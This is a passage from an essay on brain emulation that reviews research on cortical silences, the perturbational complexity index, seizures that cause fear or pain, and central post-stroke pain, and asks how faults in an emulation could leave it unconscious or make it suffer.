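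In an emulation, split errors in long axons could have the same effect. Each region might pass every test against recordings from the matching region of the original, while the emulation as a whole is unconscious. Cutting the connections also deprives each region of excitation from the others, which can silence it. When surgeons cut the fibres beneath a patch of living cortex, its neurons begin to alternate between bursts and silence. Some separated parts might still feel something, as the two halves of a surgically divided brain perhaps do.

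### Cortex that falls silent after each response

In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) examined what stops these responses in unresponsive patients. They used a magnetic coil held against the head to make the cortex beneath it fire, and recorded the response with scalp electrodes. They tested 16 unresponsive patients with their eyes open and 20 healthy people, eight of whom they also tested in deep sleep.

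In every patient, fast electrical activity dropped about a tenth of a second after the pulse, a sign that the neurons had stopped firing. The same drop occurred in the sleepers, but never in healthy people who were awake. After stimulation near the back of the head, the effect of the pulse remained detectable for about 167 milliseconds in the patients and 248 in healthy, awake people. Neurons start firing again after such a silence, but no longer in step with the pulse, so its effects go no further.

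All 16 patients came from a group that the researchers already knew to have unusually simple responses, so the result can't show how common the silences are among unresponsive patients in general. The main evidence that the silences block consciousness is that the earlier they came, the earlier the response stopped growing more complex. In one patient, the silences also faded as consciousness returned over two weeks.

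Rosanova and colleagues suggest several causes, including lost input from the brainstem, severed connections, excessive inhibition and thalamic neurons that fire in bursts. The simplest to reproduce in a model is adaptation, a current that builds up as a neuron fires and makes it less likely to fire again. In the neuron model used by Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, the adaptation current $w$ decays between spikes and jumps by a fixed amount $b$ at each one:

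$$\tau_w \frac{dw}{dt} = -w, \qquad w \to w + b \ \text{ at each spike}$$

With $\tau_w$ at half a second, a neuron firing 10 times a second builds up an average adaptation current of $10 \times 0.5 \times b = 5b$. Sacha and colleagues set $b$ to 5 picoamps for waking, which gives 25 picoamps, and to 120 for deep sleep, which would give 600. A steady input of about 120 picoamps is enough to make a resting neuron in this model fire, so the larger adaptation current soon stops the neuron from firing.

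The effect on a network can be abrupt. At low values of $b$, a network with no outside input has two stable states, silence and sustained firing. Above a critical value, only silence is stable. As the neurons fire, adaptation pushes the network past that point and firing stops. The adaptation current then decays, firing can start again, and the cycle repeats. In a simulated human brain that used this model for each of 68 regions, raising $b$ was enough to turn waking activity into the slow waves of sleep.

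The critical value depends on how long synapses stay active, and Sacha and colleagues use this dependence to model general anaesthesia. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, prolongs inhibition. Lengthening inhibitory signals in the simulated brain from 5 to 7 milliseconds, along with a moderate increase in adaptation, also produced slow waves. A modeller could easily misjudge the duration of inhibition by 2 milliseconds. If the wrong value were used throughout the cortex, this one mistake might have the effect of an anaesthetic.

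This fault can be invisible until someone disturbs the network. Destexhe and colleagues describe simulations with two levels of adaptation. Spontaneous activity looked much the same at both levels, but a pulse caused silences only at the higher one. Emulations built from plain leaky integrate-and-fire neurons can't have the fault in this form, because those neurons have no adaptation current, but too much inhibition could still silence them.

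### The perturbational complexity index

Since silent and disconnected brains respond to a pulse in simple ways, the complexity of the response might indicate whether someone is conscious. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned this idea into a number, the perturbational complexity index or PCI. They calculate it as follows:

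1. A magnetic coil pulses the cortex, typically around 200 times, while 60 electrodes record the responses.
2. Software estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals and keeps only activity that reliably follows the pulse.
3. The result goes into a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. Each entry is 1 if the pulse activated that place at that moment, and 0 otherwise.
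4. A compression method called Lempel-Ziv, related to the one in zip files, counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the grid.

If the grid has $L$ entries, a fraction $p$ of them are 1, and the count of patterns is $c_L$, then

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c_L \log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The score compares the grid with a random grid that has the same proportion of 1s and would score about 1. Suppose a grid has 100,000 entries and half are 1s. A random grid would need about 6,000 patterns, so a response whose grid needs 3,000 scores 0.5 and one whose grid needs 1,200 scores 0.2.

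A response scores low if it stays in one place, and also if it spreads everywhere but every region does the same thing. One volunteer showed both. The index was 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep it fell to 0.21 for a pulse whose effect stayed local, and a stronger pulse that set off a wave across much of the cortex scored only 0.23. Casali and colleagues reported these ranges:

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
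| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome (conscious but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recently emerged from the minimally conscious state | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Light propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | 0.19–0.31 |
| Deep sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |

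One sleeper scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement sleep and reported a dream on waking. This suggests that the index doesn't depend on noticing the outside world or being able to move, which is useful for an emulation without a body.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) looked for a threshold on the index that would separate conscious from unconscious conditions. They measured 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. A threshold of 0.31 separated the two conditions without error, but the team chose it to fit these same people, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. They then applied the threshold to patients who couldn't communicate, which was a harder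 test. It classed as conscious 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and nine of 43 whom doctors had diagnosed as unresponsive.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), a group in Moscow, repeated the test with the same threshold in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*. They found high values in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and four of 11 unresponsive ones. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the team had no outcome for the fourth. A high value in an unresponsive patient could therefore mean hidden consciousness or a false alarm, and these cases are too few to show which is more common.

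Later work has mostly supported the index as a clinical tool. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), a review by international experts, calls it reliable for patients with severe brain injuries and notes that it works regardless of their background brain activity. The evidence is mixed on whether a higher value means a more capable patient. In *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability* (2025), a faster version of the index correlated strongly with minimally conscious patients' scores on a behavioural scale, but Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference between minimally conscious patients with more and less complex behaviour.

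### Measuring the index in an emulation

The index would be easier to compute for an emulation than for a person, because researchers could stimulate chosen neurons directly and record every region without a skull in the way. They could also repeat the test from the same checkpoint as often as they liked, but they would have to vary the background noise each time. In a chaotic network, one extra spike can eventually change the activity everywhere, so if researchers compared two otherwise identical runs, with and without a pulse, they could mistake meaningless differences for a complex response.

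Sacha and colleagues have already computed the index on simulated brains. They pulsed part of the right frontal lobe in their 68-region model, with 60 runs for each condition. The index was clearly higher in the waking version than in the versions simulating deep sleep or anaesthesia, as it is in people.

But the model does not distinguish xenon from ketamine. Sacha and colleagues represented both drugs by shortening excitatory signals, which lowered the index. Casarotto's team had classified people under xenon as unconscious and people under ketamine as conscious, because ketamine often causes vivid dreams, and the threshold separated the two groups correctly. A low score for ketamine would therefore wrongly imply that people dreaming under it were unconscious. If an emulation left out whatever distinguishes the two drugs' effects, its index might wrongly suggest that it felt nothing.

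Models of individual patients have done worse. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) reports a related index for simulations fitted to patients and healthy people. The averages were in the expected order, at 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. But values within each group typically varied by more than 20 points, which is too much to classify an individual patient. The index is also on a different scale from Casali's, so the threshold of 0.31 does not apply to it.

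To use that threshold for an emulation, researchers would need to simulate the signals at the scalp and process them as they would a patient's. Alternatively, they could put the emulation into a sleep-like state and check whether it scores higher in its normal state.

If an accurate human emulation scored low on the perturbational complexity index after pulses to many sites, that would be fairly good evidence that it felt nothing. Testing one site wouldn't be enough, because a pulse to damaged cortex may get no response even in a conscious person. Even in people, a low score isn't proof, since two of Casarotto's minimally conscious patients fell below the threshold.

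A high score would show much less. Sacha's whole-brain model consists of a few hundred equations for the average activity of large groups of neurons, and very few people would think it conscious when it scores as awake. A high score is informative in people because we already know that human brains can be conscious, but an emulation's score can't establish that programs can be. Integrated information theory, which helped to inspire the index, implies that a high score from a program on an ordinary computer is irrelevant to whether the program is conscious. The index also doesn't measure valence, so a high score is compatible with bliss or agony.

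### Silence and partial repair

These faults are the most likely to produce an emulation that simply doesn't work. Their nearest human equivalents are dreamless sleep, coma and general anaesthesia, and people who come out of these states usually report no experiences from them. They may have had experiences they don't remember, and a few patients do wake during surgery, but the lack of reports fits the measured collapse of brain responses in these states. The faults can also affect the whole cortex at once, leaving no healthy region that could produce fear.

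The risk of suffering begins when someone repairs a fault that abolishes consciousness. For example, adaptation that is too strong can silence an entire cortex, and correcting that one parameter could restore complex activity everywhere. Memory, speech and movement depend on many other details that might still be wrong, so the emulation could be awake, confused and unable to do anything useful. Because the change can be abrupt near the critical value, many adjustments might seem to have no effect until a small one restores experience.

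In patients recovering from comas, behaviour can lag behind the brain's recovery. Most minimally conscious patients already have more complex brain responses than people under deep anaesthesia, though they can't hold a conversation. Among the unresponsive patients in Moscow, those with a high perturbational complexity index (PCI) did as badly on the behavioural scale as those with a low one. A developer who judged repairs only by what an emulation could do might therefore not notice that it had begun to feel.

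Repairing an emulation's brainstem could switch on arousal and pain together, long before the emulation could report either. The parabrachial nucleus, which relays pain signals to the rest of the brain, is next to the spot that Fischer and colleagues linked to coma.

Developers could reduce these risks by keeping adaptation at a sleep-like level until they had fixed everything else, then lowering it. They could check the wiring and the responses of single regions this way. But they can test speech, memory and deliberate movement only in an awake brain, so they would eventually have to wake an emulation without knowing whether those functions worked.

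## Runaway excitation and seizures

Too much activity can disable a brain as thoroughly as too little. When inhibition is too weak, each spike sets off more spikes than the network can cancel, which in a living brain often causes a seizure. During some seizures a person experiences nothing at all, while during others the person feels certain for a minute or two that they are about to die. An emulation with too little inhibition could end up in either state.

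### Brunel's network

Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, worked out when excitation runs away in a randomly wired network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Four fifths of the neurons excite their targets and one fifth inhibit them, roughly as in the cortex. An excitatory spike raises the target's voltage by a small amount $J$, and an inhibitory spike lowers it by $gJ$, so $g$ is the relative strength of inhibition. If each neuron receives $C_E$ excitatory connections and $\gamma C_E$ inhibitory ones, its average input from the rest of the network is

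$$\mu = C_E\, J\, \tau\, \nu\,(1 - g\gamma)$$

where $\nu$ is the firing rate and $\tau$ is the neuron's leak time, as before.

Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether the network damps or amplifies a rise in firing. With $\gamma = 0.25$, excitation and inhibition cancel exactly at $g = 4$. At $g = 5$ the bracket is −0.25, and any rise in firing produces extra inhibition that brings it back down. If a modeller sets inhibition 30 percent too low, $g$ is 3.5, the bracket is +0.125, and a rise in firing produces more firing.

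What finally limits the rise is the refractory period, the 2 milliseconds after each spike in which a neuron can't fire again. It caps the rate at 500 spikes a second. Below $g = 4$, Brunel approximates the rate as

$$\nu \approx \frac{1}{\tau_{rp}}\left[1 - \frac{\theta - V_r}{C_E J (1 - g\gamma)}\right]$$

where $\tau_{rp}$ is the refractory period and $\theta - V_r$ is the 10 millivolts between a neuron's reset voltage and its threshold. In a network with 4,000 excitatory connections per neuron, each worth 0.2 millivolts, $C_E J$ is 800 millivolts. At $g = 3.5$ the formula gives $500 \times (1 - 10/100) = 450$ spikes a second, close to the maximum.

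Brunel also simulated a network of 12,500 neurons at four settings. In the table, an outside input of 1 is just enough to bring a neuron to threshold without input from the rest of the network.

| $g$ | Outside input | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Almost all neurons fire together, regularly and at high rates |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | The network pulses 22 times a second, and each neuron fires about 5 times a second |
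| 5 | 2 | Overall activity is fairly steady, and each neuron fires irregularly, about 38 times a second |
| 6 | 4 | The network pulses 180 times a second, and each neuron fires irregularly, about 61 times a second |

The third setting is the most like a healthy, waking cortex. Changing only $g$, from 5 to 3, turns it into the first.

Whether a network falls silent also depends on the outside input. If that input is weak and inhibition is strong, the network stays almost silent. If both are weak, near-silence and saturation are both stable, so a disturbance may be enough to make a quiet network saturate. When Brunel gave the excitatory and inhibitory neurons different properties, some settings allowed both low, irregular firing and saturation. An emulation with such settings could pass every test at rest and then saturate when it received a strong stimulus.

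The neurons fire in synchrony when every connection has the same delay. With even a small spread of delays, they still fire near their maximum rate but no longer in synchrony. Delays in a brain vary a great deal, so neurons in an accurate emulation with too little inhibition would probably saturate without synchronizing.

### How modellers avoid it

People who build realistic models of the cortex have to deal with runaway excitation. Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018), in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, modelled one layer of a mouse's primary visual cortex with 45,000 neurons. After setting everything else, they adjusted the strengths of the synapses within the layer by hand, scaling all the connections of one type together. They aimed for realistic average firing rates "while avoiding synchronous epileptic-like activity". They tuned the model on two half-second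 trials, one with a moving grating and one with a grey screen, and it then reproduced many of the responses real mice had to films, photographs and flashes.

This procedure produces a plausible mouse cortex, but it doesn't recover the synapses of any particular mouse.

Software can now do the tuning. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes an Allen Institute model of all the layers of the same area, with about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. An optimiser adjusted the synapses until the model's firing resembled recordings from mice, which took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor. Networks of this kind often fall into runaway excitation or near-silence during training, but this one did neither. It was already stable before training, with synapse values that the team had derived from biological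 measurements.

This suggests that accurate data can keep an emulated network stable without much tuning. But the optimiser could change only the strength of a connection, not whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. If a map had mislabelled inhibitory neurons as excitatory, training could only compensate for the error elsewhere. And when Ito and colleagues stopped requiring realistic synaptic strengths, the model matched the recorded firing about as well with a different pattern of connections, so realistic firing rates are weak evidence that the synapses are right.

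The same team silenced small groups of inhibitory neurons, each about 1 percent of the network. Silencing those with the strongest outgoing connections raised firing almost everywhere. Silencing those with the weakest made excitatory neurons in the upper and middle layers fire less, probably because the silenced cells mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells. So the number of inhibitory neurons an emulation has lost is a poor guide to its risk of seizure, because losing 1 percent of the network could raise or lower that risk depending on which ones are lost.

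Runaway excitation can also be confined to one part of a network. Chakraborty and Morrison (2025), in *Excitation-inhibition balance in cortical networks with heterogeneous cluster sizes and its applications*, simulated 5,000 neurons and grouped the excitatory ones into clusters, with more and stronger connections within clusters than between them. When the clusters were equal in size, the network stayed close to balance. When their sizes varied widely, the largest cluster became hyperactive and most of the others fell nearly silent. Weakening the large clusters' excitatory connections in proportion to cluster size prevented this. An emulation that uses one number to scale every synapse, as Shiu's fly model does, could have the same fault in any region that is unusually large or densely connected.

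How a network is wired can also limit the spread of activity. Kaiser (2008), in *Brain architecture*, describes simulations of 1,000 nodes without inhibition. When the nodes formed clusters within clusters, activity could persist without spreading through the whole network, which did not happen in randomly wired networks of the same size. Merge errors make an emulation's wiring more random, so they might weaken this protection.

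### Seizures in CerebroSim and in patients

Feng and colleagues have produced something like epilepsy in CerebroSim, their simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. They published firing plots for 5,638 neurons from four blocks of the cortex that handles touch. In the normal run, firing is even in every layer. In the epileptic run, excitatory neurons fire in irregular clusters, especially in the upper and middle layers, while inhibitory neurons fire at a fairly steady rate and no longer closely follow the excitatory activity. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in coordination between excitation and inhibition, but they don't say which parameters they changed to cause it.

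This is far from the saturation in Brunel's network, and in that respect looks more like a real seizure. In *Dynamic Balance of Excitation and Inhibition in Human and Monkey Neocortex* (2014), Dehghani, Peyrache and colleagues recorded individual neurons through electrodes in patients' temporal lobes. Excitatory and inhibitory activity rose and fell together in waking and in sleep, but this balance broke down in all six seizures they examined, from two patients. In the seizure they describe most fully, some cells of each type fired faster while others slowed or stopped, and inhibitory cells dominated at first. Balance usually returned within tens of seconds of the end of a seizure, but occasionally took minutes.

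CerebroSim's plots reveal almost nothing about experience. They cover fewer than one in ten million of its neurons, all in an area for touch, so they can't show whether the disturbance reached anything like a fear circuit. Even a complete recording wouldn't settle the matter, because CerebroSim's connections are random and it probably lacks the detailed circuits that turn activity into fear or pain in a human brain.

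### Loss of awareness

Generalised seizures involve both halves of the brain from the start, while focal seizures begin in one place. Generalised seizures include convulsions and absence seizures, in which a child typically stares blankly for several seconds and then carries on. Cavanna and Ali (2011), in *Epilepsy*, describe generalised seizures as leaving minimal responsiveness and subjective experience, and focal seizures as disturbing consciousness more selectively.

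Some absence seizures interrupt what a person is doing and others don't. *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures* analysed 1,032 seizures in 39 patients and found that the disruptive ones were more intense across most of the brain from the start. This contradicts the older view that disruption depends on a few particular regions or on the seizure's length.

Temporal lobe epilepsy, the most common kind of focal epilepsy, alters consciousness in 60 to 80 percent of patients, according to *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*. This is puzzling because the temporal lobe isn't one of the structures that keep a person awake.

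One explanation is that the seizure shuts those structures down. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* describes fast activity in the temporal lobe during seizures that impair consciousness, while the frontal and parietal cortex show one or two slow waves a second, much as in deep sleep or coma. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* proposes that activity spreading from the hippocampus inhibits the arousal systems and deprives them of excitation. These systems include the nucleus basalis, which supplies much of the cortex's acetylcholine.

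Another explanation is that the seizure makes distant regions too synchronised to carry different information. Recordings from inside the skull support this, since patients who lost consciousness in temporal or parietal seizures had a widespread rise in synchrony. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* reviews this evidence and adds that activity in the frontal and parietal cortex falls in absence seizures but rises in the stiffening phase of a convulsion. Consciousness can apparently disappear either way. The review also notes a lack of data on how the brain responds to a pulse during such seizures, so researchers can't yet use the perturbational complexity index to help decide between the explanations.

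The figure of 60 to 80 percent probably overstates how often experience stops. Doctors judge consciousness during a seizure by whether the person responds and whether the person is aware of events, which they usually check by asking what the person remembers. *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*, the International League Against Epilepsy's position paper, gives the example of a woman who has an intense feeling that familiar music is playing. She hears people talking but can't make out what they say, and she doesn't react to being touched. The league classes her consciousness as impaired, but she is clearly having experiences.

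People can also remain aware during a seizure without being able to respond. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* describes a patient who screamed, punched and kicked for up to a minute without answering anyone, and afterwards recalled what had happened. The guide classes his consciousness as preserved because the seizure had stopped him from speaking but had not impaired his awareness. A developer who saw an emulation thrash about and fail to answer questions would have no grounds for assuming that it felt nothing.

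### Fear, pain and ecstasy

Many focal seizures begin with an aura, a feeling or sensation that people often remember even if they forget what follows. Cao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value*, reviewed the records of 146 consecutive patients who had surgery for drug-resistant epilepsy at a Beijing hospital. Thirty-one of them (21 percent) had felt sudden fear for no reason at the start of at least one seizure, not counting ordinary fear of having a seizure.

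Other studies of focal epilepsy give figures from 7 to 36 percent. The lowest figure comes from people whose epilepsy had no known cause, and the highest from people with scarring in the inner part of the temporal lobe, close to the amygdala. All of these studies count patients rather than seizures, so they don't show what share of seizures are frightening.

Surgery stopped disabling seizures in 110 of the Beijing patients. Among these, 15 of the 69 with temporal lobe epilepsy had felt fear, as had seven of the 14 with frontal lobe epilepsy and two patients whose seizures began towards the back of the brain. The operations ended the fear in all 24, which is good evidence that the seizures had caused it. In the last two patients, the fear perhaps arose because the activity spread to the amygdala. A fault in an emulation might likewise lie some distance from the circuit that produces the fear.

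Fear during a seizure usually lasts between half a minute and two minutes, compared with five to ten minutes for a panic attack, according to *Ictal Fear or Panic Attack, This Is the Question*. (Ictal means occurring during a seizure.)

Painful seizures are much rarer. Garcez, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Paroxysmal pain as the only presentation of focal epilepsy*, say they affect 0.2 to 2.8 percent of people with epilepsy. Their patient, a 55-year-old man with a brain tumour, had abrupt, excruciating pain in his right arm and the right side of his face, which epilepsy drugs controlled. *A rare but treatable cause of recurrent chest pain* cites estimates as high as 23.6 percent and suggests that people differ in what they count as pain. It also says that pain rarely occurs without other symptoms, so doctors may overlook it.

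*Somatosensory Auras in Epilepsy* reports that seizures causing pain on one side of the body usually arise in the posterior insula or the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex. These areas are small, which may be why so few seizures hurt. In *Ictal semiology of epileptic seizures with insulo-opercular genesis*, Martinez-Lizana, Brandt and colleagues (2021) compared 46 patients whose seizures began in or around the insula with 46 matched patients whose seizures began in the temporal lobe. Even in the insular group, the most prominent feature was abnormal movement of part of the body, rather than pain; 80 percent of these patients had such movements.

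A seizure elsewhere in the insula can be blissful. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman whose seizures had started with intense well-being since she was 12. While assessing her for surgery, doctors stimulated the front of her right insula through an implanted electrode, and she felt the same pleasant floating as in her seizures and "a sweet shiver" in her arms. When they stimulated her right amygdala, she felt something like anxiety. The two sites were a few centimetres apart, so whether excess activity feels good or bad can depend heavily on where it occurs.

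Ecstatic seizures appear to be very rare. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* cites a review that found only 52 published cases, but some patients keep such feelings from their doctors, and some are reluctant to take medication that would end them. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* notes that only some people feel bliss when the insula discharges or receives a current. In *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, Picard, Mulatti and colleagues reported three people who felt ecstasy under stimulation though their seizures were not ecstatic, where doctors had previously described only two.

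When a seizure produces a strong emotion, it seems far more likely to be fear than joy. Case reports and surveys aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large: joy appears in 52 published cases, and fear in a fifth of one hospital's surgical patients.

### Forgotten seizures and confusion afterwards

Almost everything above depends on what patients remember, and seizures often disrupt memory. In *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia*, Saouda, Kassem-Scott and colleagues (2026) describe a 27-year-old man whose seizures they recorded on video in hospital. In all four recorded seizures, he shouted that he was about to die and begged someone to hold him. He told his mother that if she didn't, she would find his corpse, and he reminded her of the daughter she had already lost. He spoke Urdu or English to his mother, who understood both, and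 only English to the staff. Afterwards he remembered nothing, and he was astonished when he heard the recordings.

His speech suited each listener, referred to a real death and answered what people told him. That is about as much evidence as one person can have of another's fear, although in principle he might have said all this without feeling anything. If doctors had relied on his memory, they would have recorded four seizures without any experience. Surveys must miss some cases like his, so the true frequency of ictal fear is probably higher than the published figures.

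How much higher is unclear. In many forgotten seizures, the person also stops responding and the cortex shows the slow waves of deep sleep, so these seizures may not have been terrifying. One well-documented case proves only that amnesia and terror can occur together.

An emulation with fixed synapses would always have this problem. It could keep something in mind while the relevant neurons kept firing, but it couldn't form a lasting memory, so asking it an hour later whether a fault had hurt would be useless. Researchers would have to ask during the fault. If they didn't ask then and replayed the run from a checkpoint, they would repeat any suffering.

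People are often confused for minutes or hours after a seizure. The woman who hears familiar music is mildly confused afterwards and has to work out where she is. Pain can also continue after a seizure. *Painful Todd's* reports a patient who had prolonged pain and weakness on one side of the body after seizures that began in the insula. Doctors reproduced the pain by stimulating that area.

Confusion after a seizure occurs while the brain is recovering. Most simple models leave out the slow chemical changes that cause it, so an emulation might return to normal almost as soon as the excess firing stopped. An emulation that includes those changes could remain confused after the seizure, and its developers might wrongly assume that the problem is over once the abnormal firing stops.

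### Which runaway states could be terrifying

An emulation that saturated completely, as Brunel's network does at $g = 3.5$, would probably feel nothing. Nearly every neuron would fire close to its maximum rate regardless of its input, so neither fear nor pain could exist as a distinct pattern. The closest human state is a generalised convulsion, which seems to involve little or no experience even though real neurons behave much less uniformly.

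The moments before saturation could be worse than saturation itself. In people, a focal seizure may begin with fear and impair consciousness only as it spreads. An error that weakened inhibition everywhere would probably saturate the whole emulation within a fraction of a simulated second, leaving little time for any experience, but a seizure that spread from one damaged area might take many seconds.

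Runaway excitation is most dangerous when it stays in a fear or pain circuit. If inhibition failed only in the amygdala, the rest of the emulation could still understand that something was terribly wrong, as the man who begged his mother to hold him seemed to. The same fault in the posterior insula might cause excruciating pain. In most other places it would probably be less unpleasant, causing tingling or twitching, for instance. In some it might have no noticeable effect. *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* points out that some seizures begin in areas where the discharge causes no symptoms until it spreads.

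An emulation might also lack the protection that unconsciousness gives many patients. If temporal lobe seizures impair awareness by shutting down arousal, they could not do so in an emulation whose cortex is permanently set to its waking chemistry. The emulation could then stay conscious through a seizure that would make a person black out. If excessive synchrony is the cause instead, the emulation would lose awareness much as a person does. Both mechanisms may contribute, in which case the emulation would be only partly protected.

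A seizure in an emulation might not end. Most human seizures stop by themselves within a few minutes, partly because neurons become less excitable and the chemistry around them changes. Plain leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses lack these changes, and in Brunel's model the high firing rate sustains itself. Terror that lasts two minutes in a patient could continue in an emulation until the run ends.

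Runaway activity confined to the amygdalae would also be easy to miss with a check on total firing. Each human amygdala has roughly 12 million neurons, so the pair make up about 0.03 percent of the brain's 86 billion. If all the neurons in both amygdalae fired at ten times the average rate, activity across the whole brain would rise by about a quarter of one percent. Developers would need a separate limit for each small region involved in fear or pain, and software that halts the run when any region exceeds its limit.

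## Pain produced by damage inside the nervous system

Pain usually starts with an injury to the body, but damage to the brain or spinal cord can also cause it. After a stroke, a person may feel that one arm is burning or freezing although nothing is wrong with the arm. Doctors call this central pain. It often lasts for the rest of a person's life, whereas painful seizures usually end within minutes. An emulation with a healthy virtual body could in principle have central pain too, because the cause lies in the brain's wiring.

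The best-studied form is central post-stroke pain. Berati, Enz and colleagues (2025), in *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin*, quote a description of it as "among the most spectacular, distressing, and intractable of pain syndromes". The 16 patients they examined rated their pain 5 out of 10 on average, and two in five of those who described how it affected them called it torturing. Many people with central pain also have allodynia, which is pain from something harmless such as a light touch or a cool draught, or hyperalgesia, which is a greatly heightened response to something mildly painful.

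### From spinal cord to cortex

Nerve endings that detect damage send signals to the spinal cord, where they excite a second set of neurons. The axons of these neurons cross to the other side of the cord and climb towards the brain in a bundle called the spinothalamic tract, which also carries signals about temperature. *Stroke-Induced Central Pain* (Mohanan, Nithya and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes onward from the thalamus. The lateral route runs through the ventral posterolateral nucleus, a cluster of cells towards the thalamus's outer edge, to areas of cortex that register a pain's location and strength. The medial route runs through the middle of the thalamus to the cingulate cortex, which has more to do with how unpleasant the pain feels. Other branches reach the periaqueductal grey, which can strengthen or weaken pain signals by acting on the spinal cord.

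Most of these signals go to cortical areas other than the primary somatosensory cortex, the main area for touch. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain* (Lemos, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dum and colleagues used a herpes virus that passes from neuron to neuron to trace the pathway in monkeys. About 40 percent of the tract's output reached the posterior insula, 30 percent the neighbouring parietal operculum, 25 percent the middle of the cingulate cortex and 5 percent the primary somatosensory cortex. An emulation could therefore have a perfect primary somatosensory cortex and still lack almost all the cortex that pain signals reach first.

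Cutting the tract on one side of the spinal cord makes the opposite side of the body insensitive to pain and temperature below the cut. Surgeons sometimes do this to relieve severe cancer pain. The relief is immediate, but some patients who live long enough develop a new, burning pain in the numb area. Many people with central pain likewise have constant pain in a part of the body, such as a hand, where they can't feel a pinprick properly.

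### How often damage causes pain

Most strokes don't cause central pain. *Alteration of White Matter in Patients with Central Post-Stroke Pain* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which it affected about 8 percent of all stroke patients and 18 percent of those who had lost some sensation. Berati and colleagues give a range of 1 to 12 percent across studies, and 25 to 33 percent after strokes in the thalamus. *Pharmacotherapies for Central Post-Stroke Pain* cites a pooled estimate of 11 percent for stroke patients in general.

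In the largest study, 431 of the 15,754 people followed (2.7 percent) had central pain, which is near the bottom of this range (Mendoza and Carmona, 2026, *Central Poststroke Pain*). Yet their review repeats an estimate of one third, which is closer to the rates in some small hospital studies. Osama, Abo Hagar and colleagues (2018, *Central post-stroke pain*) followed 65 consecutive stroke patients in Egypt for six months, and 23 of them (35 percent) developed it. A very large study can easily miss mild cases, and a specialist hospital may attract severe ones, so the true figure for all strokes is probably one in ten or somewhat lower.

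Some published rates have no usable denominator. Gulati, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome*, report a prevalence of 13.9 percent, or 100 of the 720 patients they screened. But only 125 of the 720 were eligible for the study, and all 100 cases came from those 125. The rate among the patients they excluded is unknown.

Pain is much more common after spinal cord injury than after stroke. WikiMSK's *Central Neuropathic Pain* reports that about 53 percent of people with spinal cord injuries have neuropathic pain, meaning pain from damage to the nervous system. Some of that pain comes from crushed nerve roots rather than the cord itself, so the figure for central pain must be lower. The contrast with stroke still makes sense because the spinal cord is roughly as wide as a finger, so a serious injury is likely to damage the spinothalamic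 tract, whereas most strokes miss the pain pathway. The pain often seems to come from legs in which the person feels nothing else. In 2008 Gunnar Wasner and colleagues reported that central pain was more likely when part of the spinothalamic tract had survived the injury.

### Where the damage lies

*Investigating brain dysfunction in neuropathic pain with MRI* reflects a common view that this kind of pain requires a lesion, generally one involving the spinothalamic tract. Recent maps of stroke damage are consistent with this view. *Neuroanatomy and lesion networks of central poststroke pain* (2025) links the pain to the lower rear part of the thalamus and the white matter next to it. Lemos and colleagues add the side of the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem, the posterior insula and the parietal operculum. All these places lie on the route from spinal cord to cortex.

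But damage in a place where it can cause pain often causes none. Park and colleagues compared 17 people who had central pain with 26 who did not, all with strokes in the thalamus or the nearby basal ganglia. They used a brain scan that traces bundles of fibres, and divided each result for the damaged side by the result for the healthy side. The ratio for the number of spinothalamic fibres they could trace was similar in both groups, at 0.47 with pain and 0.40 without. The ratio for a measure of how well aligned the fibres were was lower in the group with pain, at 0.79 compared with 0.98.

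This suggests that the state of the surviving fibres matters more than how many the stroke destroyed. The scans took place six months after the strokes, though, so the difference could also result from the pain or from the brain's response to the injury.

### Lost inhibition

In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that the lateral thalamus normally restrains the medial thalamus, so that damage to the lateral part releases pain. A simple formula shows how this could work:

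$$P = \max(0,\; M - kL)$$

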